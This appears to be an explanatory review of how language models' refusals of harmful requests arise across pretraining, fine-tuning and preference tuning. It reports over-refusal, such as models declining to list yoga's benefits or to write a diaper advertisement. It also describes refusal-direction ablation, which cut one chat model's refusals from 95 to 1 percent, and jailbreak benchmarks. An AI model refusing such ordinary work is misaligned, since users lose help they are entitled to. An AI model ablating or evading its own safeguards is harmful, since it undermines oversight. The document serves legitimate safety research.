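# How responses to harmful requests change from base to instruction-tuned to preference-tuned language models

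## The training stages and how responses to harmful requests are measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually train a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers then makes the base model respond to instructions, and further training on preferences or rewards adjusts which responses it gives. The developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage.

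Checkpoints of one model can respond very differently to the same harmful request. A base model may continue the text, while the finished chat model usually declines. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining, SFT or preference tuning produces these refusals. They also disagree about how far into a response the change extends. A tuned model might differ from its base model throughout a response, or mainly in the first few tokens, where it starts either to decline or to help. Researchers call the second pattern shallow safety alignment.

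### What each stage trains on and rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the token that comes next. This objective does not distinguish harmful continuations from harmless ones. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, scientific PDFs and other sources (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A base model may still have been trained on chat-like text. The Olmo team followed pretraining with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", and deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in that mix before any stage called fine-tuning.

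SFT keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. Each training item is a prompt $x$ with an example response $y$, and the loss adds up the model's surprise at each token of the response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the example. If the example answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal, the loss falls as that refusal becomes more probable. The preceding tokens always come from the example, so a refusal in the data trains the model only to start refusals and to continue them.

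How the training code combines token losses also matters. In *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) point out that averaging the losses within each example first gives every example equal weight. A token in a one-line refusal then counts for much more than a token in a long essay. They chose to sum the losses instead, which weights all tokens equally.

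Preference tuning replaces the single example answer with a comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and fit a reward model $r_\phi$ by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The language model then writes responses of its own, and training maximizes the reward minus a penalty:

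$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, usually the SFT checkpoint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the KL term is a sum of contributions from each position. The reward is a single score for the whole response.

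Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs and skips the separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction is a response's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the stage. At the start both fractions equal 1, the bracket is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the loss drops to about 0.63. With a larger $\beta$, the same shift in probability lowers the loss more, so the loss flattens out while the model is still close to its reference.

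The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall because a refusal became more likely or because a compliant answer became less likely. It can also fall when both become less likely, if the compliant answer's log probability falls more. The Tülu 3 models were trained with a variant that divides each log ratio by the length of its response, to counter a bias towards long answers.

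DPO takes much less compute than RLHF. When Lambert and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning against a reward model, average scores were similar, but reinforcement learning took about 28 hours on two computing nodes and DPO took about 4 hours on one. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use DPO for their preference stage, so their checkpoints are direct evidence about DPO but only indirect evidence about RLHF.

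Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, but it replaces the learned reward model with a check of the answer. In Tülu 3, the reward is 10 if a program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. Its 29,946 prompts consist of school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Olmo 3 drops the KL penalty and adds code and general chat, with a second language model scoring the quality of chat responses.

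### Why a stage is more than its objective

Each training stage uses its own data as well as its own objective, and the data differ a great deal between stages. A difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints may therefore reflect the change in data as well as the change in objective.

In Tülu 3, safety and non-compliance prompts make up 110,983 of the 939,344 SFT prompts (about 12 percent) and 63,695 of the 425,145 prompts in the pool for DPO (about 15 percent). Some of these are harmless prompts, included to discourage needless refusals. The RLVR data have none. The share is smaller in Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning branch of Olmo 3, at about 4 percent of SFT prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6 percent for DPO. Its reinforcement learning data have no safety category, but some of the chat prompts come from the Tülu 3 SFT data and from logs of real conversations, so they may well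 include a few harmful requests.

The labels on the preference pairs matter at least as much as their number. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated each candidate response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. Whether a refusal beat a compliant answer to a harmful prompt therefore depended on how GPT-4o applied those four criteria. Olmo 3 Think uses no ratings. Its preferred responses come from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, on the theory that the gap in capability is the useful signal. Neither design tests what DPO would do with pairs that people had labelled for safety.

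The SFT stage also differs between models. For Olmo 3 Think, the Olmo team reused Tülu 3's safety prompts but had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, write the answers, whereas Tülu 3 had relied heavily on GPT-4o. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a visible reasoning trace, starts its SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, so a comparison of "base" with "Instruct SFT" in that family covers two rounds of fine-tuning.

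Developers also choose which checkpoint to release. Lambert and colleagues picked the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model for its scores on mathematics and instruction-following, so any change in refusals at that step is partly a by-product of selecting for other skills.

A cleaner experiment holds the training objective fixed and changes the data. Tülu 3 includes one such experiment for safety. Retraining the SFT stage without its safety datasets lowered the average safety score by about 18 points and left most other skills roughly unchanged. Olmo 3 allows a different comparison with its RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

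Comparisons like these need the intermediate weights. Tülu 3 provides SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, built on base models that Meta released. Olmo 3 provides every stage at 7 and 32 billion parameters, together with the training data. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus as other releases with data for the whole training process. Some open-weight releases don't include every stage. Qwen3 32B, for instance, has no released base model. Outsiders generally cannot run the earlier checkpoints of closed models, so they depend on whatever stage-by-stage scores the developer publishes.

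### Refusal rate, unsafe rate and over-refusal

If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed without the neighbour noticing, a model refuses when it declines to help, with or without giving a reason. The response is harmful compliance when the model gives help that would work. A base model may instead give an incoherent non-answer, such as treating the request as the first line of a list and adding five more questions about sheds. A model over-refuses when it declines to help a user who has lost the key to their own shed.

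The refusal rate is the share of responses that decline a request. The unsafe rate is the share that a judge (a model or rule that labels responses) finds to give harmful help. Some responses do neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%, though people often assume they do. For example, given 100 requests like the one about the neighbour's shed, a base model might refuse 10, give usable help on 40 and ramble on 50, while the tuned model refuses 60 and gives usable help on 40. The refusal rate rises from 10% to 60%, but the unsafe rate stays at 40% because all the new refusals replaced rambling.

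A response may also open by declining and then explain the lock anyway. A rule that looks for refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, while a judge of harm would count it as unsafe. Or the response may suggest talking to the neighbour, which is safe but not strictly a refusal.

This matters most at the base end of the comparison, where non-answers are common. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints and found an unsafe rate of 39.0 percent for the base model on one prompt set; it would be a mistake to conclude that the model refused the other 61 percent. Their definition is explicit about this. For harmful requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $K$ sampled responses to each, the unsafe rate is

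$$\widehat{U} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_{ik})$$

where $h$ is 1 if the judge finds substantive help towards the harmful request and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula mentions refusal.

Reasoning models write a visible trace before the final answer, and the trace can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore report one rate for harm in the final answer and another for harm in either part. Some responses hit the length limit before reaching a final answer. Latif and colleagues exclude these from the answer-only rate rather than counting them as successful refusals, and separately report the share of responses that have a final answer.

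Lambert and colleagues instead built their safety score mostly on refusals. A classifier named WildGuard labels each response as refusing or complying, and the score is the average accuracy over six benchmarks. Only two of the six also check that the model answers harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the other four. A Tülu 3 safety score and an Olmo 3 unsafe rate from Latif and colleagues measure different quantities, and they also differ in judge and prompt format.

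### The prompt sets

A harm probe is a fixed harmful request that researchers give unchanged to every checkpoint. Most of the evidence about training stages comes from a few public sets of these probes. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions. SORRY-Bench has 440 and comes with a judge model that labels whether a response fulfils the request. AILuminate's public demonstration set has 1,200 prompts.

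HarmBench covers categories including cybercrime, weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright violations. The Tülu 3 evaluation uses 321 of its prompts. JailbreakBench is a collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks on safeguards with defences against them. Many evaluations, including Tülu 3's, also contain requests deceptively worded to get around a refusal. Scores on these requests measure how robust a model's refusals are, which is a stricter test than whether it declines a plain request.

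XSTest is designed to detect over-refusal. It contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that share their vocabulary, for example through figures of speech, words with two meanings or questions about historical events. Overall accuracy is hard to interpret on its own because two models with equal scores could be making opposite mistakes. A model that refused every prompt would score 44 percent, and one that refused none would score 56 percent.

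The number of prompts in each set limits how small a difference it can detect. With one response per prompt, a measured unsafe rate of 10 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±3 points on SORRY-Bench, a little under ±2 on AILuminate, and about ±4 on the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest. Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt usually narrows the margin, because both are tested on the same easy and hard prompts. Even so, a gap of a point or two between adjacent stages deserves little weight unless it recurs across sets.

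Two of the six benchmarks used for Tülu 3 are the test portions of WildGuard and WildJailbreak, whose training portions supplied most of the safety data for SFT. The team removed training prompts that overlapped closely with test prompts, but the style and categories still match, and the recipe's held-out evaluations include no safety benchmark. High refusal scores on these two benchmarks show that the model learned from its safety data, but they are weaker evidence of how it responds to kinds of harmful requests that the data did not cover.

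## The view that refusal is already learned in pretraining

Web text used in pretraining contains many passages in which someone declines a request, and a model that predicts such text well has to give refusals some probability. If that is enough for a model to learn to refuse, SFT and preference tuning raise the probability of something the base model already does some of the time, rather than creating refusal.

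This view makes a behavioural claim, that base models refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and a mechanistic claim, that chat models refuse using internal features learned in pretraining. The behavioural claim could be true without the mechanistic one, for example if fine-tuning created a new mechanism for refusal alongside the old one.

### Base models refuse some harmful requests

In 2024 many researchers still assumed that base models do not refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) wrote that a base model given a question is likely to produce another question, and that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". They offered this as background rather than as a finding.

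In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda (2024) tested the assumption by giving 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase of apology or inability. The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, while the matching chat models refused 90 percent.

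Differences in prompting explain some of the conflict with the earlier assumption. Kissane and colleagues put each request into a chat format that labels one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant, while Arditi and colleagues gave base models the bare instruction. After an "assistant" label, a base model has to predict what an assistant would write next, and a refusal is a reasonable prediction. Kissane and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a great deal.

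Other base models also refuse, at quite different rates. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates between 15 and 48 percent for models that had only been pretrained. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a refusal rate of 21 percent for the Llama 3.1 8B base model on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

Base models refuse harmless requests less often than harmful ones. In the test by Du and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 base model refused only 1 percent of ordinary instructions. Ordinary instructions also differ from harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, so XSTest is a harder comparison because its safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. On that set, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the Olmo 3 7B base model refused 56.3 percent of unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent of safe ones. A model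 that refused at random, or whenever a violent word appeared, would not produce that gap.

The same base model gave harmful responses to 27.3 percent of the unsafe prompts, and about one response in six was neither a refusal nor harmful. So it can distinguish many of the requests it should decline, but it is far from declining them reliably.

### Chatbot text and filtering in pretraining data

A base model may have learned its refusals from another chatbot. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and its refusals soon became part of the web text that developers collect. Some developers also deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. The Qwen2 Technical Report describes adding instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen 1.5, Qwen2's predecessor, was pretrained on similar data, its base model was already partly trained to behave like a chat model. Olmo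 3's midtraining raises the same concern about its base model.

Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If the filter removed passages in which a harmful request gets a helpful answer, refusals would make up a larger share of the remaining answers to such requests, even though the filter added none. This is a conjecture, not a measured effect.

Both possibilities weaken the idea that ordinary human writing is enough to teach a model to refuse, though neither undermines the claim that the checkpoint refuses before fine-tuning. Older models are better evidence on whether human writing is enough. The web data for LLaMA 1 predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet its base model refused about half of the requests. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, which EleutherAI trained on a public corpus from before ChatGPT, refused 13 percent, though its rate depends heavily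 on the prompt. Text from ChatGPT therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may explain why the newer base models refuse so fluently and so often.

The older models' refusals are also less convincing. LLaMA 1 often gave a short, blunt reply, while Vicuna, the chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. In further tests, LLaMA 1 also produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", which claim that the model does not understand the request or cannot help. Someone on a web forum might similarly reply that they can't help with a shed lock because they have never picked one. A phrase-matching rule counts such a reply as a refusal, even though the reason given is unrelated to any harm to the shed's owner.

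Replies of this kind are common online, which may partly explain the behaviour. The 48 percent average is therefore hard to interpret, since some of it could come from base models imitating people who don't know the answer. The selective refusals of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 are better evidence of a response to harm, but both models were released after ChatGPT, so their training data may include its refusals. Models trained on the oldest corpora avoid this problem, but their refusals are the weakest evidence that a model is refusing because a request is harmful.

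### The refusal direction and its transfer to base models

Whether chat models use the same mechanism as their base models is a question about what happens inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activation vectors of each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

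$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{a}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the activation vector for instruction $x$ at one layer and one token position. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the harmful group averaged $(5, 2)$ while the harmless group averaged $(1, 2)$. The difference would be $(4, 0)$, so the direction would point along the first entry, the only one where the groups differ. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts with little effect on other behaviour.

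They then removed the component along $\mathbf{r}$ from the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct as it ran, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95 percent to 1 percent. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ led models to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. The pattern held across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

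Researchers can look for the direction in base models too, because the formula doesn't require fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues compared the activations of base models from four families with the refusal direction of each model's chat version. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that fine-tuning repurposes a representation that pretraining had already formed.

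That comparison leaves open whether a base model that represents a request as harmful uses that representation to refuse. Kissane and colleagues tested this by computing one direction from each base model and another from its chat version, then applying both to the base model. Adding the direction made the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests, but it also made them refuse harmless ones. Removing it nearly eliminated the refusals these two models had given on their own. This is the best evidence for the mechanistic claim that something that controls refusal in the chat model also controls it in the base model, before any fine-tuning.

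LLaMA 1 did not fit the pattern. Adding a direction still produced refusals, but those produced with the base model's direction were often incompetent. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing harmful requests. In Vicuna, removing the chat model's direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. It compares refusal directions across 11 categories and finds that refusals based on safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals that cite limited capability or an unclear request. If LLaMA 1 mostly refuses by claiming incapacity, a harmful-minus-harmless difference may be a poor way to find the mechanism. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than Gemma 2 and sometimes repeats the instruction instead of answering, so the absence of ChatGPT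 text is not the only possible cause.

### Why Du and colleagues found weaker transfer

Du and colleagues found less support for this view. They concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has little effect on the chat model. They computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and tested them on 100 of each. The base and chat directions for Llama 3.1 8B had very low cosine similarity. The table gives refusal rates in percent for the three chat models they tested. The first figure in each pair is the rate with the chat model's own direction, and the second is the rate with the base model's.

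| Chat model | Harmful requests, no change | Harmful requests, direction removed (own / base) | Harmless requests, direction added (own / base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 / 95 | 100 / 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 98 | 0 / 87 | 75 / 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 / 13 | 68 / 27 |

For Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the base model's direction has very little effect on the chat model's refusals. Qwen 1.5 is an exception that the overall conclusion omits. Removing its base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction.

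Most of the apparent disagreement between Du and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues comes from their running different tests. Kissane and colleagues mainly tested whether a chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, and it does for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's direction works in the chat model. Both results can be true of Gemma 2. Its base model may already turn a certain internal signal into a refusal, while fine-tuning supplies a stronger or differently placed version of that signal. The chat direction would then work in both models, and removing the base direction would leave the chat model's refusals mostly intact.

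For Llama 3.1, removing the base model's direction from the base model itself lowered refusals only from 21 to 17 percent. The direction therefore does not account for most of the base model's own refusals, and its failure in the chat model is weak evidence about whether the two models share a mechanism. The averaging may explain the small effect. In a base model that refuses a fifth of harmful prompts, the harmful average comes mostly from prompts that it did not refuse, so the resulting difference could reflect the request's topic or harmfulness more than the decision to decline.

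*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives this explanation some support. It reports one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along either can make it refuse harmless instructions, but the two had opposite effects in a prompting task designed to separate them. The cosine similarities that Arditi and colleagues found in base models might therefore show only that pretraining teaches models to represent harm. That would still leave fine-tuning with less to teach, but it is a weaker claim than saying that pretraining teaches refusal.

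The SFT results for Llama 3.1 are harder to interpret. Adding the base direction to the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, compared with 8 percent for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced an internal tendency to refuse. However, Meta did not train its Instruct model from the Tülu 3 checkpoint. The two models share a base but differ in developer, data and training recipe, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of DPO.

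A comparison within a single OLMo family, an earlier Allen Institute project, avoids that confusion. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested the family's released checkpoints on 60 AdvBench prompts. The base checkpoint refused few of them, while the SFT checkpoint and the three after it refused nearly all. Removing the refusal direction had a negligible effect on the base model and a clear effect from SFT onwards. The base model's low refusal rate is evidence against the behavioural claim for this family. The negligible effect of removing the direction adds less evidence than it seems to, because the base model made few refusals that the removal could prevent.

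*SafeEvo* supports the pretraining view with a different method. It searches base models for small circuits that can produce refusals on their own, and each circuit it finds has less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. Every circuit refused 100 percent of harmful queries outside the data used for the search, while the whole base models refused at most 48 percent. This fits the idea that pretraining leaves a capacity for refusal that the rest of the network usually overrides. However, the search selects components because they produce refusals, and a perfect score on harmful queries does not show that a circuit would answer harmless ones.

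### How the first words change a base model's response

If the capacity is already there, a small push should bring it out. Wang and colleagues tested this by fixing the first few tokens of a response and letting the base model write the rest. They divide the probability of a response into two factors:

$$P(\text{response}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{continuation, given the opening})$$

All three probabilities are for one fixed prompt. A model may perform very well after a certain opening but poorly overall because it rarely starts that way. Training can then improve its results by making that opening more likely, without changing how the model continues.

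Wang and colleagues' main experiments concern mathematics. Fixing a two-token opening raised the Olmo 3 7B base model's accuracy on a standard test from 42 to 78 percent. The RL-Zero version, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 75 percent without it. When Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning themselves, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. This is direct evidence that, for mathematical reasoning, a later training stage made an existing behaviour more likely.

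They also ran a smaller study of refusals on XSTest. The base model answered each prompt eight times, and WildGuard labelled the responses. Two of the openings contained the same everyday word and differed only in punctuation and whitespace. All figures are percentages.

| Fixed opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
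| An apology | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| Everyday word, first form | 38.3 | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| Everyday word, second form | 81.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The apology is the weakest evidence of what the base model had learned, because it supplies the beginning of a refusal and the model then refuses safe prompts almost as often as unsafe ones. Qi and colleagues had also supplied the beginning of a refusal to other base models.

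The second form of the everyday word contains no hint of refusal, yet with it as the opening, the model refused more unsafe prompts and slightly fewer safe ones than it did with no fixed opening. Its responses typically began by considering what the user wanted, and for unsafe requests they often noted that the act was illegal before declining. The weights were the same in every condition, so the base model must already have been able to refuse selectively at this rate, but it was not likely enough to start its responses in the right way.

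The harmful rate of 42.4 percent may overstate compliance, because WildGuard's label also covers responses that only begin to comply or only repeat the request. But the gap between 42.4 and 0.2 percent is far too large for this to explain. A control that kept the rest of the opening fixed and changed only what came before the word gave the same two rates.

### Linking openings to training data

Wang and colleagues attribute the large effect of punctuation to associations in the training text. Olmo 3's midtraining data include synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models, and 83 percent of these traces open with the word in question. A base model that sees the word in its usual position may continue in the style of such a trace. With the other punctuation, the word may lead into casual conversation or instructions.

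To look for this link inside the model, they stored activation vectors from thousands of training documents and sorted them by document type, such as reasoning traces, code, science papers and web pages. For the safety study, they added 1,186 documents containing paragraphs that open like a chatbot refusal. These came from Olmo's pretraining and midtraining sources, which confirms that the base model had seen such text. They then sampled points in each response, found the ten most similar stored vectors, and counted how many came from each type of document.

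After the apology, responses moved closer to the refusal documents. After both forms of the everyday word, they moved closer to reasoning traces, although one form led to selective refusal and the other to more harm. For the form that led to selective refusal, all nearest neighbours at the end of the opening were reasoning traces, as were 11 to 16 percent later in the response. For the other form, the share was 25 percent at the opening and 4 percent afterwards.

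These are correlations. Wang and colleagues tested the causal role of training data only for reasoning. They replaced the everyday word with "chicken" throughout the midtraining data and retrained the model. Opening a response with "chicken" then gave 37.2 percent accuracy on the mathematics test, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data. They ran no equivalent experiment on refusals, such as removing the refusal documents and retraining, so the claim that particular training documents taught Olmo 3 to refuse is plausible but untested.

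The effect of an opening also depends on the model. The opening that made Olmo 3 refuse more selectively made the Qwen3 4B and 14B base models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, although opening with an apology still led them to refuse. One would expect this if openings get their effects from each model's own training data. The results also mean that no single opening is enough to measure how much refusal a base model has learned.

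### Putting safety text into pretraining

Experiments that deliberately change the pretraining data come closer to a causal test for refusal. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on altered data. They scored web text for harm and filtered it, and rewrote harmful passages with context and warnings, producing about 100 billion tokens of synthetic text. They turned the most harmful passages into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. In many of these, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations so that the model would not associate refusal with a single format. They also rewrote the dialogues as articles on ethics, and marked unsafe passages with a special tag that a modified decoding method could steer away from.

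Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful output, fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Refusal dialogues were only one of the changes, so this drop does not measure their separate effect. It also need not mean that the model refused more often, because filtering may have left it with less harmful knowledge.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) separates the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning more cleanly. It describes training models with regular safety reflections during pretraining and testing the base models before any SFT. On the JB-Completions test, the attack success rate was 9.89 percent for the ordinary base model and 2.92 and 1.01 percent for two versions trained with reflections. The ordinary model's low rate left limited room for improvement, but the difference arose entirely before fine-tuning.

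These experiments still use next-token prediction, but much of the added text resembles what other developers reserve for SFT, so the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning depends partly on when the model sees the data. The experiments show that pretraining can make a model safer when developers supply suitable text, but they cannot show how much refusal a model learns from an ordinary web corpus.

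Safety-oriented pretraining can also produce over-refusal, which Maini and colleagues report modestly reduced helpfulness. *Beyond Safe Data* gives examples from SafeLM. The model refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and refused to design a diaper advertisement on the grounds that it would not assist with children's products.

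## The view that supervised fine-tuning makes refusal dependable

A base model that refuses a fifth or even half of harmful requests is a weak safeguard. On a second view of where refusals come from, SFT adds most of the missing refusals. Pretraining may give the model the ability to refuse, but the model refuses regularly only after it has learned from example refusals.

A small amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could be enough to switch a model from helping to refusing. Suppose that after some harmful request a base model gives 40 percent probability to an opening that declines and 45 percent to one that helps. Greedy decoding picks the most likely option, so the model helps every time. If SFT moves ten percentage points from helping to declining, it refuses every time. Real models spread their probability over many openings, but the measured refusal rate can still jump after a modest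 shift.

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that keep the base model and the training method fixed and vary only the refusals in the data.

### Adding refusals to a helpful model

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with chatbot-written answers, and added between 0 and 2,000 safety examples to train different versions of each model. To make the safety examples, they took 2,000 questions that people had used to try to get harmful answers from a model and rewrote them as instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe answers, which were mostly refusals.

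When LLaMA 7B was trained only to be helpful, 44 of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues read were unsafe. Adding as few as 100 safety examples to the training data made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. Bianchi and colleagues put the useful amount at about 3 percent of the training data, or a few hundred examples. The larger LLaMA model and Falcon showed similar patterns. The safety examples hardly changed general ability. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, was 77.16 percent with no safety examples and 77.09 percent with 2,000.

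Bianchi and colleagues scored harm with a second model that predicts a rating from 0 (no harm) to 4 (strongly harmful). On 100 malicious instructions, LLaMA fine-tuned on data that included 500 safety examples averaged 1.22, while MPT-7b-chat, an open chat model trained partly on human preference data about harmlessness, averaged 1.65. The absolute values call for some caution because the scoring model had learned only from conversations in which people were trying to provoke harm, and it also gave high scores to answers to harmless instructions. Adding harmless conversations to its training data corrected this without changing the overall pattern, which was also supported by OpenAI's moderation tool and a blind comparison by two of the researchers.

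Training on larger numbers of safety examples caused over-refusal. On 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave an overcautious response more than half the time. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about ±14 points, but over-refusal also rose with the number of safety examples.

The refusals also depended on how the training requests were phrased. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. A model that had learned to refuse "How do I get into my neighbour's shed?" might still comply with "Write a guide to getting into my neighbour's shed." So a few hundred refusals can make a model much safer without teaching it a general rule about harm.

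### How the dose works in newer models

The effect also appears in models newer than LLaMA 1 and Falcon. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned four base models on 1,000 general examples plus 0, 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data. They did this with each of three sources of general examples: a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4; the human-written Dolly; and LIMA, a small curated set drawn largely from web forums and guides.

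The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first figure in each pair is the average percentage of harmful requests refused across four test sets, and the second is the percentage of safe XSTest prompts refused.

| Refusals added | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 / 9 | 22 / 6 | 26 / 6 |
| 100 | 82 / 22 | 87 / 17 | 72 / 12 |
| 200 | 88 / 25 | 91 / 16 | 80 / 14 |
| 500 | 91 / 34 | 92 / 19 | 77 / 13 |

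The first 100 refusal examples produce most of the gain. On Dolly, they raised the refusal rate from 22 to 87 percent, and another 400 added only 5 points. On Alpaca, the extra 400 added 9 points, while the refusal rate on safe prompts rose by 12.

Small differences in refusal rate between models trained on different numbers of refusals are partly noise. Mistral 7B trained on Dolly refused 87 percent of harmful requests with 100 refusals in its training data, 67 percent with 200 and 87 percent again with 500. It's hard to see why adding a second hundred refusals would make the model less safe and adding another 300 would reverse the effect.

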